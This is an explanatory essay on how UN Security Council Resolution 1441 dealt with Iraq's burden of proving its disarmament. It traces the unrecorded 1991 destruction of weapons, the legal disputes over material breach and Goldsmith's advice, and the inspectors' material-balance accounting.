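# UN Security Council Resolution 1441 and the demand that Iraq prove its own disarmament

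## Iraq's disarmament duties and the secret destruction of 1991

In Resolution 1441, of 8 November 2002, the United Nations Security Council found Iraq in breach of its duty to disarm and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq answered that it had no banned weapons left. That was broadly true, but Iraq could not prove it, because it had destroyed most of its banned weapons in secret and had no proper records of the destruction. Four months after the resolution, a US-led coalition invaded. The duty to disarm and the secret destruction both date from the spring and summer of 1991, just after the Gulf War.

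Iraq had been building these weapons for two decades by then. It began work on chemical weapons in 1968 or 1969, signed its first contract for Scud ballistic missiles in 1972 and had a biological programme by about 1974, according to *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working paper by UNMOVIC, the last of the UN inspection bodies. During the war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, Iraq used chemical weapons and missiles extensively and increased the Scud's range to 650 kilometres to reach Tehran. It also gassed its own citizens, killing an estimated 5,000 people in the town of Halabja in March 1988. By January 1991 Iraq had a large arsenal and was working on a nuclear weapon.

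After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council cut off nearly all trade with Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology of the inspections, an air offensive began on 17 January 1991, a ground attack then drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait within four days, and a ceasefire followed on 28 February.

### What Resolution 687 required

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the formal terms of that ceasefire. Twelve members voted for it on 3 April 1991, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq had to give up all its chemical and biological weapons, along with the stocks of agent, the components, and the laboratories and factories behind them. It also had to give up every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres, along with related parts and plants, though shorter-range missiles remained legal. Iraq had to promise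 not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons and to place any weapon-usable nuclear material under the exclusive control of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes.

Iraq had fifteen days to submit a declaration giving the location, amount and type of every item on the list. A special commission would then inspect the places Iraq had named and any others the commission chose. Iraq had to surrender the chemical and biological items to the commission, but could destroy the missiles itself under the commission's supervision. Monitoring with no end date would follow, to make sure that Iraq did not rearm.

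The words "under international supervision" were important because the Council would not take Iraq's word that it had disarmed, given its history. The resolution's preamble refers to Iraq's past use of chemical weapons and to reports that it had tried to obtain nuclear material in violation of its treaty obligations. Supervision also made record-keeping easier. An inspector who watches a missile being blown up can strike it off the list that day, so nobody has to reconstruct the event afterwards.

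The missile accounts of the special commission, known as UNSCOM, show the difference. Its closing account of Iraq's disarmament circulated as UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). The entry for the 48 missiles that Iraq destroyed under supervision in early July 1991 is a single line recording that UNSCOM verified the destruction as it happened. For the 85 that Iraq destroyed on its own, UNSCOM had to start from Iraqi paperwork and analyse remnants excavated in 1996 and 1997, and it could account for engines from only 83.

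The ceasefire would take formal effect only once Iraq notified the UN that it accepted all these terms, including disarmament. Iraq did so within days, and the president of the UN Security Council confirmed in writing that it had met the condition. As early as August 1991, the Council described Iraq as being in "material breach", a violation serious enough to release the other parties from their side of an agreement, in this case the ceasefire.

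Sanctions also depended on disarmament. The embargo on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, would end only when the Council had approved a compensation programme for the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. Until then the embargo would continue, even if nobody had shown that Iraq still had weapons, and any of the five permanent members could withhold agreement. Iraq therefore carried the burden of proof, since an unresolved question of fact could keep the embargo in place.

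UNSCOM dealt with the chemical, biological and missile programmes, first under the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus and from July 1997 under Richard Butler, an Australian. The IAEA, then under Hans Blix, dealt with the nuclear programme. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, which took over the same task under Blix. UNMOVIC began inspecting in November 2002. The Council ended its mandate in 2007, and the commission closed in February 2008, according to NTI's *Iraq Missile Chronology* (2008).

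### The order to destroy

Iraq delivered its first declarations on 18 April 1991. They covered part of its missile force and part of its chemical arsenal. In them, Iraq also denied having a nuclear or biological weapons programme, according to a written answer Lord Cavendish of Furness gave the House of Lords that November (Hansard, 1991).

These omissions were planned. According to UNSCOM's reconstruction, the Iraqi presidency collected reports that spring on which weapons had survived the war. A high-level committee that included Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz then decided to hand over only some of them, mainly the least modern. Iraq would keep production equipment and technical documents so that it could restart the programmes later. It would hide its work on VX, the most toxic known nerve agent, and its ability to build long-range missiles at home, and it would say nothing about biological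 weapons. Iraqi officials later told inspectors that they had kept weapons back for about two months because the country's existence was under threat.

Saddam Hussein also miscalculated how long Iraq would have to hold out. He expected sanctions to last three years at most, according to officials questioned by the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. The group's final report is usually called the Duelfer report. A government that expects a short embargo and lax inspectors has reason to make a few concessions and wait.

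In June 1991 Iraq blocked UN teams at two sites and moved equipment out, but IAEA inspectors photographed components for making nuclear weapons during a confrontation at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad. At the end of the month the heads of both inspection bodies went to Baghdad to demand assurances of compliance.

Iraq's leaders then changed course and decided to destroy part of the hidden stock. UNSCOM dated the committee's decision to late June. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam gave the order in July to Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law who ran Iraq's weapons industries. Iraqi statements to UNSCOM dated Kamel's own instructions to early July. These dates are broadly consistent. In early July UNSCOM supervised the destruction of the 48 declared missiles, and by the middle of the month Iraq was blowing up another batch that the inspectors did not know existed. The UN came to call this second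 operation the "unilateral destruction".

Iraq used crude methods that made it very hard to count afterward what had been destroyed. *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation To The UN Security Council* (1998) describes how Iraq blew up missiles and warheads and buried the pieces in the desert. It also melted damaged missile components in foundries, sent the ingots to scrap yards, and dumped gyroscope parts in rivers and canals.

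Iraq also did not destroy everything. At least three missiles remained after the summer. In July, Izzadine al-Majid, a major in the Special Republican Guard, received missile-production equipment diverted from the destruction and hid it at a private villa in Abu Ghraib, where it stayed until March 1992. Iraq had carried out a real destruction but concealed a smaller amount of material, and this did much to make its later account hard to believe.

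Butler gave the Council a table comparing what Iraq declared in 1991 with what it kept back. "Special" warheads are those for chemical or biological agents.

| Weapons | Declared to UNSCOM | Retained in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical munitions, filled or empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Missiles ready for use | 48 | 85 |
| Launchers in working order | 5 | 9 |
| Warheads, special | 30 | 45 |
| Warheads, conventional | 18 | 83 |
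| Launchers not in working order | 5 | 0 |
| Biological weapons | 0 | All |

So Iraq held back about two thirds of its operational missiles and more than half of its chemical weapons. The right-hand column needs some care because it rests largely on what Iraq said after it stopped denying that the weapons had existed, and that account kept changing. Seven months after Butler's briefing, UNSCOM used Iraq's newest declarations to list 165 conventional warheads in the secret destruction, compared with 83 here. Some of the difference may come from warheads that were still in production in 1991. Even so, the count roughly doubled in under a year, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether anything is missing.

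Iraq said it destroyed its biological weapons and agents in the summer of 1991, along with other banned weapons. But it continued to hide the biological programme and converted the main factory, Al Hakam, into a civilian plant to disguise its purpose. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme only in July 1995, and to weapons only that August, after Hussein Kamel had defected to Jordan.

### The admission and the missing records

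By the end of 1991 UNSCOM had concluded that Iraq was holding things back, and it told Iraq that it had evidence. According to UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996), Iraq admitted in March 1992, some nine months after the order, that it had concealed 85 operational missiles, more than 130 warheads and much other material. It said that all of this was already gone.

The inspectors now knew that the weapons had existed, but they had to rely on Iraq, which had hidden them, for an account of what had happened to them. The destruction also violated Resolution 687, which allowed it only under supervision. UNSCOM examined the evidence available in 1992 and found it consistent, to some extent, with the rest of Iraq's account. It began to check the claims thoroughly only later, as it received reports that Iraq had diverted items from the destruction. In one case, aerial photographs contradicted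 the dates Iraq had given.

Written or visual records would have been the obvious way to verify the secret destruction of 1991, but Iraq told the Security Council in a letter of 17 November 1997 that it had kept none. Iraq described the destruction as "carried out entirely unrecorded" and explained that "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody."

Iraq's claim that it did not foresee in July 1991 having to prove any destruction seems strange, because in April it had accepted a resolution that made destruction under inspectors' supervision a condition of ending the embargo. The claim makes more sense if Iraq planned in July never to mention the weapons. A government that intends to deny having had a missile would not want a record of its destruction, since inspectors might find it. UNSCOM drew roughly that conclusion, holding that Iraq had chosen its methods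 so that nobody could establish precisely what, or how much, it had destroyed. Iraq denied any intention to mislead and told inspectors that it had only wanted to be rid of items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM".

The word "entirely" was also an overstatement. In late 1995 Iraq had given UNSCOM an inventory of the missiles it had destroyed, and UNSCOM used Iraqi documents in its missile accounts. But Iraq's evidence fell far short of a record made during the destruction. The Iraq Survey Group later judged that Iraq had assembled its declaration of the destruction from eyewitness accounts, without matching serial numbers.

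If the secret destruction was meant to shorten the disarmament process, it failed badly. The Iraq Survey Group judged that the destruction and the failure to document it greatly complicated verification and so prolonged the sanctions. Amir al-Sa'adi, who had been Hussein Kamel's deputy in the weapons industries and later advised Saddam, thought the decision as damaging to Iraq as the decision to invade Kuwait. His comparison is easier to understand given how the embargo worked. Every doubt about 1991 gave some member of the Council a reason not to let the embargo lapse, and by 1995 the Iraqi economy had reached its lowest point.

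### The end of inspections in 1998

Butler told the Council in June 1998 that the unilateral destruction was UNSCOM's biggest verification problem because it affected every category of weapon. By then relations were close to collapse. That August, Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still held prohibited items or declare it disarmed. The Council's system required Iraq to disclose and the inspectors to verify. UNSCOM refused the demand, arguing that shifting the burden of proof to the inspectors would risk serious error because Iraq controlled access to the most basic information.

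Iraq also had less to gain from cooperating than the text of Resolution 687 suggested. In 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that Washington opposed lifting sanctions automatically once Iraq disarmed. The Arms Control Association took this to mean that the United States would keep sanctions in place while Saddam ruled, and thought this removed Iraq's only incentive to cooperate.

On 5 August 1998 Iraq suspended cooperation with inspections, and on 31 October it stopped the monitoring as well. It briefly backed down in mid-November under threat of attack. UNSCOM and the IAEA pulled their staff out on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began three days of air strikes, and Iraq declared the inspections finished. A UN panel that reviewed the results in March 1999 found that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated" but that important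 questions remained open.

For almost four years after that, the only UN inspections in Iraq were limited visits to declared nuclear sites. UNMOVIC's teams arrived in November 2002 and had less than four months before the invasion. Afterwards, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

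## What Resolution 1441 required Iraq to prove

When the Security Council sent inspectors back to Iraq in November 2002, it gave them more power than UNSCOM had ever had, but it was much less clear about what Iraq had to show them. The demand that Iraq prove it had disarmed left open who had to bring the evidence, who would lose if the evidence was inconclusive, and how strong the evidence had to be.

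### Evidence, persuasion and certainty

Lawyers distinguish between the duty to produce evidence, the duty to persuade and the standard of proof. A party with the duty to produce evidence must present something to examine, such as a document, a witness or a piece of wreckage. If it presents nothing, it can lose before anyone weighs the other side's case. The duty to persuade, which is the burden of proof in the strict sense, matters when all the evidence is in and the judge still cannot tell what happened. The party with that duty then loses. The standard of proof is how sure the judge must be before accepting a claim. In English and American courts, most civil claims need only be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

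One of Iraq's open cases shows why the difference matters. Iraq told inspectors that it had lost 550 mustard gas shells after the Gulf War. Suppose it had produced evidence from two officers who remembered the loss, and the inspectors found them believable but could not rule out that the shells were sitting in a bunker. If Iraq only had to show that the loss was more likely than not, the officers' testimony might be enough. If it had to make the inspectors nearly certain, the case would stay open. If the burden of proof was on the inspectors to show that Iraq still held the shells, the same testimony would settle the case in Iraq's favor.

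### The operative paragraphs

The Council adopted Resolution 1441 by fifteen votes to none, acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), a press release from the day of the vote, reproduces the full text.

In paragraph 1 the Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, in particular because it had not cooperated with the inspectors or completed the disarmament steps required in 1991. In paragraph 2 the Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and set up a tougher inspection system to bring disarmament to "full and verified completion".

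Together these paragraphs work as a presumption that Iraq was already in breach, which stands until somebody rebuts it. If Iraq did nothing, it would remain in breach, and its accusers had nothing further to prove on that point. An unsigned British paper from November 2002 put this in the language of criminal law. The Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the war chaired by Sir John Chilcot, quotes the paper in *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action* and thinks it most probably came from Britain's mission to the UN. The paper argued that someone who started from paragraph 4 would treat Iraq as innocent until proved guilty, while someone who started from paragraphs 1 and 2 would conclude that "Iraq is guilty but released on a suspended sentence/parole". It urged London to take the second approach.

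However, the presumption did not establish that Iraq had weapons. In paragraph 1, the Council found that Iraq had failed to cooperate and to complete the required steps, but a state without weapons can fail in both ways. Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 was one such failure, and Iraq could not repeat it under supervision. The finding was therefore accurate even though Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles.

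Paragraph 3 gave Iraq 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and of other delivery systems such as drones. Iraq had to list any weapons and their precise locations, along with its laboratories and factories. It also had to describe chemical, biological and nuclear work that it considered civilian. Everything in the declaration had to be true, and Iraq could leave nothing out. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, thought the deadline was too short for the civilian chemical and biological programmes. At the vote, he said that a delay there would not count as a violation, according to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, *4644th meeting* (2002).

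Paragraph 3 did not expressly require evidence to support the declaration, and it did not require that anyone be satisfied with the declaration. An early US and British draft, put online by the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq (CASI), had come close to the second requirement. It said the declaration must be "acceptable" as well as accurate, but negotiators removed the word "acceptable".

Under paragraph 4, "false statements or omissions" in Iraq's declaration "and" a failure to comply and cooperate fully would constitute "a further material breach". The "and" is ambiguous. If it joins two conditions, a further breach requires both, so a false declaration would not be one as long as Iraq cooperated. If it joins two items on a list, as in "theft and fraud are crimes", either one is enough. The United Nations press office read it the second way and wrote that any false statement or omission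 would count. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, left the point open in *The Attorney-General’s advice of 7 March* (2003), his confidential opinion for Prime Minister Tony Blair on whether a war would be legal.

If either item is enough, the paragraph is very strict, because it does not require an omission to be deliberate or large, and even a forgotten crate would count. This soon became a practical problem when inspectors found a small number of empty chemical warheads for 122-millimetre rockets in a bunker southwest of Baghdad. Iraq said it had overlooked them since 1991. In *An Update on Inspection*, his briefing to the Council on 27 January, Blix (2003) accepted that this could be true but added that the warheads could also be the tip of an iceberg.

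Paragraph 5 gave the inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any site, including underground areas, and to any record. They could interview anyone in private, inside Iraq or abroad. They could therefore look for evidence themselves instead of waiting for Iraq to provide it. But the Council also demanded in paragraph 9 that Iraq cooperate "immediately, unconditionally, and actively". The word "actively" is the closest the text comes to requiring Iraq to produce evidence, since a government that only grants access is cooperating passively.

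The remaining paragraphs covered what would happen if Iraq failed to comply. Paragraph 11 directed the heads of UNMOVIC and the IAEA to report immediately any Iraqi interference or failure to disarm. Under paragraph 12, the Council would then meet "in order to consider the situation". In paragraph 13, the Council recalled its repeated warnings that Iraq would face "serious consequences".

Resolution 1441 does not use the words "burden of proof" or set a standard for how strong Iraq's evidence had to be. The phrase "governing standard of Iraqi compliance" in the preamble refers to the Council's resolutions as the rules for Iraq's conduct, not to a measure of evidence. The word "verified" in paragraph 2 implies that somebody other than Iraq had to be satisfied, but the Council did not specify how satisfied, or what should happen if the inspectors could not reach a conclusion. It also did not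 list the questions Iraq had to answer, although Resolution 1284 of 1999 had provided for a list of defined tasks.

In their speeches after the vote, several ambassadors partly clarified what the resolution had left unclear. Bulgaria's Stefan Tafrov and Ireland's Richard Ryan both placed the duty to persuade on Iraq. Tafrov described a final chance for Iraq "to convince the international community that it possesses no weapons of mass destruction", and Ryan said that Iraq had to "reassure the world finally". France's Jean-David Levitte said instead that the inspectors would verify that Iraq had no such weapons, and that they would need Iraq's complete cooperation to do it. None of the three said how much certainty would be enough.

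### A state with nothing left to declare

Under these rules, a government that had destroyed all its banned weapons and kept no records would declare that it had no such weapons, that it had destroyed them years ago and that it had no papers to show. A government hiding a hundred missiles would submit the same declaration, so an inspector could learn almost nothing from it about whether the weapons still existed.

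A government that is hiding missiles can also comply more easily than one that has none, by leading the inspectors to them and letting them supervise the destruction. On 27 January Blix said Iraq had to either present banned items for elimination or provide evidence that nothing remained. A government with nothing left has no items to present, and it has already lost the best means of proving that they are gone. If it keeps truthfully declaring "none", anyone convinced that the weapons exist will treat the answer as an omission under paragraph 4.

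Declarations can still be useful, because a long one contains thousands of details about imports, production, dates and people that inspectors can check against suppliers' records and against each other. A liar has to keep all of these consistent, so a detailed, truthful account should gradually become easier to believe than a false one. Iraq was at a disadvantage because the details inspectors most needed concerned destruction that nobody had properly recorded, and because it had already submitted several declarations that proved false.

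### The declaration of 7 December 2002

Iraq met the deadline with a declaration of about 12,000 pages, in which Iraq repeated that it had held no weapons of mass destruction when the inspectors left in 1998 and had not made or acquired any since.

Twelve days later, Blix (2002) gave a preliminary assessment in *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*. Some Council members had received the working version of the declaration only a day earlier. Blix found little new information about weapons. The biological part was essentially a rearrangement of a declaration from September 1997, and the chemical and missile parts relied largely on texts from 1996. Most of the new material covered activities since 1998 that Iraq described as permitted. Iraq also explained more fully what had happened to the ingredients for its chemical agents, but this did not settle the open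 questions.

Individual governments said they had convincing evidence of Iraqi weapons. Blix said UNMOVIC could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's statements. Most issues remained open "simply because there is a lack of supporting evidence", and the inspectors had information that seemed to contradict Iraq in only a few cases, including its account of how much anthrax it had made and destroyed.

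The distinction matters because paragraph 4 listed only false statements and omissions. Evidence that contradicts a statement suggests it is false, but a statement can be true without supporting evidence. On the same day, US Secretary of State Colin Powell nonetheless said that the declaration's gaps amounted to "another material breach", according to the Arms Control Association's chronology *Disarming Saddam*. Some gaps may have been omissions in the ordinary sense. But where only proof was missing, Powell's conclusion follows only if Iraq had more to disclose, which was the question in dispute.

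Iraq left out at least one thing it plainly knew about. In February 1999 it had given a UN panel a document with a table of its imports of growth media, the nutrients used to cultivate bacteria. In December 2002 it resubmitted the document without the table, which covered about 650 kilograms. Blix thought the omission looked deliberate because the pages had been renumbered. It was also strange, since inspectors could consult the original. When Iraq's foreign minister wrote in January that Iraq had declared all its imported growth media, Blix told the Council that this was "not evidence."

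Blix came closest to supplying the missing rules on 9 January, between those two briefings. Blix (2003), in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, compared Iraq with a person accused of possessing illegal weapons. A court may acquit such a person for lack of evidence, but Blix argued that a state that has used such weapons needs to present solid evidence that they are gone, or hand over what remains. Unless the evidence gave "a high degree of assurance", inspectors could not close a file just because Iraq could not prove a negative, and would have to conclude that the item's absence "is not assured".

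On this view, Iraq had to produce the evidence and meet a high standard of proof, and doubt counted against it. That is a reasonable working rule for an inspector deciding whether to close a file, because a mistake leads to more inspection. Blix attached no penalty beyond that, and he said expressly that he was not asserting that Iraq had banned weapons. The rule is much harder to defend for a decision to go to war, where a mistake does far more harm.

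On 27 January, in the 60-day update the resolution required, Blix divided Iraq's cooperation into process and substance. He said Iraq had done "rather well" on process. UNMOVIC had carried out about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites and had got into every one, with a single delay. But Iraq would not guarantee the safety of U-2 surveillance flights without extra conditions, and none of the 11 people the inspectors had asked to interview in Baghdad would speak without an Iraqi official present.

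Iraq cooperated poorly on substance, and Blix based this criticism on the word "active" in paragraph 9. "It is not enough to open doors," he said. UNMOVIC had asked for the names of everyone who had worked on the banned programmes. Iraq supplied about 400 names at first, although UNSCOM had interviewed or identified more than 3,500 people. Powell (2003), in *Briefing on the Iraq Weapons Inspectors' Report*, took the update to mean that Iraq had not cooperated as the Council demanded.

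Iraqi officials answered that without evidence of banned weapons they should have the benefit of the doubt and "be presumed innocent". Blix rejected this, but UNMOVIC was not assuming that Iraq had banned items either. "Presumptions do not solve the problem," he told the Council. That is right for an investigator who can keep investigating. But a body that has to decide before the investigation is finished cannot avoid a presumption about how to treat the open questions, and the Council's members had not agreed on one.

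### Who could find a further breach

Council members had not agreed on how serious Iraq's conduct would have to be to count as a material breach. Ireland told the Council that it would use the definition in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a material breach violates a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. American officials spoke of "zero tolerance". In mid-November the British Foreign Office drew up examples, reproduced by the Iraq Inquiry, of what Britain would consider a material breach. These included expelling the inspectors, refusing access to a site or to important information, hiding a weapons programme, systematic harassment, and a pattern of smaller obstructions. A delay of a few hours at a gate would not normally qualify. The examples did not cover a government that gave inspectors full access but could not show what had become of its weapons.

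Blair's foreign policy adviser, Sir David Manning, told Washington that the Council "would know a material breach when it saw it". The Ministry of Defence, which had to prepare for a possible war, complained that this was no basis for planning.

The larger dispute was over who would make the finding and whether it would permit war. The US and Britain relied on Resolution 678 of 1990, which authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the region. They argued that the 1991 ceasefire had suspended that authority without ending it, so a serious enough breach of the ceasefire could revive it. Goldsmith accepted this "revival argument" in principle but noted that few academic lawyers did.

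The United States held that a breach was an objective fact that any state could judge for itself. Goldsmith knew of no other country that shared this view. Britain had always maintained that only the Council could judge a breach, so it needed to show that the Council had done so in Resolution 1441.

There is a respectable case from the text that no further Council decision was required. The Council found Iraq in material breach in paragraph 1, suspended the consequences in paragraph 2, and defined in paragraph 4 what would count as a further breach. Paragraph 12 then required the Council to "consider" the situation, which in diplomatic usage does not mean "decide". France and Russia both proposed wording that would have required a further decision, but neither proposal made it into the text. France also asked that Iraqi conduct count as a breach only "when assessed" as one by the Council,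 and that wording was not adopted either.

There was also an argument about who could report a breach. Paragraph 12 refers to a report under paragraphs 4 "or" 11, and only paragraph 11 names the heads of the inspection bodies. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441 (2002)*, a commentary published by Oxford Public International Law, reads the "or" as allowing individual states to report Iraq as well. The US ambassador, John Negroponte, had claimed that right for member states at the vote.

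China, France and Russia issued their own interpretation the same day. In *Letter dated 8 November 2002*, Zhang, Lévitte and Lavrov (2002) stated that the resolution excluded "any automaticity in the use of force". They wrote that Blix or his IAEA counterpart, Mohamed ElBaradei, would report any failure by Iraq to comply, and it would then be for the Council "to take a position on the basis of that report".

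This side also has good arguments from the text. Paragraph 4 ends by referring breaches to the Council "for assessment", an odd phrase if the Council had nothing left to assess. Under paragraph 12, the Council meets "in order to secure international peace and security", which echoes the article of the UN Charter under which the Council itself determines threats to peace and decides what to do about them. If no decision was necessary, the meeting would be a formality, and, as Goldsmith pointed out, military action could go ahead even if an overwhelming majority of the Council opposed it.

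Both sides can draw support from the drafting history. In the first US and British draft, a further breach "authorizes member states to use all necessary means", the usual diplomatic wording for authorising war. The sponsors dropped those words after France and Russia objected. The Council therefore declined to authorise force explicitly in advance, but it also declined to require a second vote explicitly.

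At the vote, Negroponte and his British colleague, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, both assured the Council that the text contained no "automaticity". Many members welcomed this, but Goldsmith was not sure whether they took it to mean that the resolution could never justify force on its own, or only that force could not follow at once. An official in Blair's office had a similar worry about the argument that Iraq was already guilty and on parole, and wrote on the paper, "Is this, tho' a hidden trigger?"

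The Oxford commentary finds the US and British position difficult to support under any rule of interpretation. It cites the assurances given at the vote, and notes that the Council kept further steps for itself in Resolution 687 and that Resolution 678 authorised only states cooperating with Kuwait's government. On the wording of Resolution 1441 alone, the French and American readings are more evenly matched. The French reading makes better sense of the word "assessment", but the absence of "decide" is easier to explain on the American one.

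The choice of reading also determined which side would lose if the Council could not agree. On the French reading, supporters of war needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. On the American reading, opponents of war would have needed a new decision to stop it, which the United States could veto. A burden of proof similarly determines who loses when a fact remains unsettled.

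### Goldsmith's advice and the British decision

In November 2002 Goldsmith told Blair's chief of staff that he was "not at all optimistic" about the legal basis for war without a second resolution. His formal advice of 7 March 2003, the day Blix told the Council that Iraqi cooperation had improved, was more favourable but still hedged. He advised that another resolution was the safest course, but that without one there was "a reasonable case" that Resolution 1441 could revive the authority to use force. He warned that a court might well disagree. He took this view partly because American officials had impressed him with their account of the negotiations, though he had little hard evidence for that account beyond a couple of telegrams.

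Goldsmith added that the argument depended on Britain having "strong factual grounds" to say that Iraq had wasted its last chance. Britain would have to show "hard evidence of non-compliance and non-cooperation", and the views of UNMOVIC and the IAEA would be highly significant.

Blix had said in January that Iraq had to prove its weapons were gone before a file could be closed. Goldsmith's advice reversed this burden for the decision to go to war, requiring Britain to prove that Iraq had failed to comply. The two rules are compatible because they govern different decisions, but a lack of evidence is enough only to keep a file open, not to justify a war. Refusing private interviews or cutting a table out of a document might count as hard evidence of non-cooperation, but being unable to account for shells lost in 1991 would not, unless Iraq was holding back what it knew.

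Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament on 17 March that he found it significant that nobody in the Council's discussions had claimed that Iraq was "in full compliance". This point was much stronger if Iraq had to prove its compliance than if Britain had to show a further breach.

The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a resolution on 24 February declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity, and another on 7 March setting a deadline of 17 March. They could not gather enough support and never put either draft to a vote.

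Military chiefs and civil service lawyers wanted something firmer than "a reasonable case". On 13 March Goldsmith concluded that the "better view" was that war would be lawful without a further resolution. The next day his office asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches, calling this "a judgment for the Prime Minister". Blair's private secretary replied on 15 March that it was Blair's "unequivocal view" that Iraq had. The letter cited both parts of paragraph 4, the false declaration and the failure to cooperate, so it no longer mattered whether the "and" between them meant that both were required. It also misquoted the paragraph, replacing "implementation" with "interpretation".

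The Iraq Inquiry criticised how the government reached this judgement. It found no sign that Blair had asked for or received considered advice on the evidence, and it could not tell which specific grounds he had relied on. Goldsmith had called the inspectors' views highly significant, but neither letter mentioned them. The Cabinet endorsed military action on 17 March without seeing the letters or the written advice that set out the arguments on both sides. The inquiry concluded that senior ministers should have examined the question of breach themselves, using formal advice.

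## How missing quantities became suspected weapons

Most of UNMOVIC's remaining questions for Iraq in early 2003 came from bookkeeping. Inspectors added up what Iraq had made or imported, subtracted what they could trace, and asked what had happened to the rest. They estimated that about 10,000 litres of anthrax were unaccounted for and presumed that Iraq might still have it. Iraq had almost certainly got rid of the anthrax in 1991, but had lied about how much it had made and where it had dumped it.

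### The material balance

Inspectors call this calculation a material balance:

*made or imported − used − verifiably destroyed = unaccounted for*

The word "verifiably" mattered most in Iraq's case. If Iraq destroyed material but nobody could confirm it, that material stayed in the remainder, along with anything Iraq had hidden, lost or never had. An inspector could not tell these apart from the remainder alone.

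The method works well for objects that are easy to count and hard to destroy without a trace. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare*, a volume of its final report, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 30 of Iraq's 75 missile warheads for chemical or biological agents and recovered remnants of at least 43 of the 45 that Iraq had destroyed on its own, so at most two were missing. But inspectors could not tell from the count what the warheads had contained. Iraq said that five had held anthrax, but UNSCOM found traces of it in seven. Mahmud Bilal, the Iraqi scientist who had directed the destruction, explained that nobody had kept records of the filling.

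An error in any of the figures used to calculate a missing quantity changes the result by the same amount. In 1990 Iraq made 39 steel tanks, each holding a cubic metre, for storing and moving biological agents, and it already had eight smaller ones. The Iraq Survey Group could account for the destruction of 25 of these 47 tanks, which left 22 missing. But elsewhere in its report, the group said Iraq might have made as many as 70 of the larger tanks, in which case 53 would be missing.

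The "used" term caused similar trouble with Scud missiles. UNSCOM was satisfied that it could account for 817 of the 819 Iraq had imported. UNMOVIC reopened the question because Iraq said it had fired 14 of them as targets in a project to develop missile defences. Some documents supported this, but UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq would have used valuable missiles that way. If inspectors reject Iraq's explanation for those 14, the number of missiles unaccounted for rises from two to 16.

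The R-400, an aerial bomb that Iraq adapted for biological agents, shows how much can depend on the "destroyed" term. Iraq had 200 casings made for this purpose. The table compares Iraq's declaration with the numbers that UN inspectors accepted and the revised account that Bilal gave the Iraq Survey Group after the war.

| R-400 casings | Iraq's declaration | Accepted by the UN | Bilal's revised account |
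|---|---|---|---|
| Blown up in secret at Al Aziziyah | 157 | 128 | 133 or 134 |
| Destroyed under supervision at Al Muthanna | 37 | 58 | 60 or 61 |
| Thrown into a river | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 192 | 199 to 201 |

Iraq declared 157 bombs at Al Aziziyah, and 128 were found there, which leaves 29 missing. Counting all three sites together leaves eight missing. On Bilal's figures, there may be none missing, or even one too many. Bilal said the figure of 157 came from the diary of an officer at the range and was wrong. That may be true, but Bilal revised the number after Iraq had dug up the site, so the new number may have been chosen to match what the diggers found. The Iraq Survey Group still listed at least 25 bombs as unaccounted for.

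Errors in several figures also add up. Suppose a factory made 10,000 litres of an agent, give or take 500, the army used 4,000, give or take 400, and soldiers destroyed 6,000, give or take 600. The best estimate of the remainder is zero. If all three errors inflate the remainder, the account could show 1,500 litres missing when nothing is. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, about 880 litres. Because the remainder is a small difference between large numbers, a modest percentage error in the production figure can exceed it.

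In Iraq's case the errors also leaned in one direction, because unverified destruction always made the remainder larger.

The Iraq Survey Group could not draw up a balance for bulk biological agents, even after interviewing the people who made them. It did not know with confidence how much of each agent each plant had produced, how much had gone into weapons, how many weapons held each agent, or how much Iraq had destroyed.

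### UNMOVIC's 29 clusters

UNMOVIC set out the unanswered questions in its working document of 6 March 2003, two weeks before the invasion. Its staff started from the two reports that closed the UNSCOM period in 1999 and checked them against a database of about a million entries. They wrote an internal paper on about 100 unresolved issues, then grouped these into 29 clusters: five on missiles, six on munitions, seven on chemical weapons and eleven on biological weapons.

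Each cluster gives the background, including Iraq's own statements and UNSCOM's findings, then UNMOVIC's assessment, and then a list of actions Iraq could take to help settle the matter. UNMOVIC included the lists because Resolution 1284 required Iraq's remaining tasks to be "clearly defined and precise". UNMOVIC believed the Council had meant this requirement to protect Iraq against "moving of the goalposts", in which inspectors would ask for more evidence once Iraq had supplied what they first wanted.

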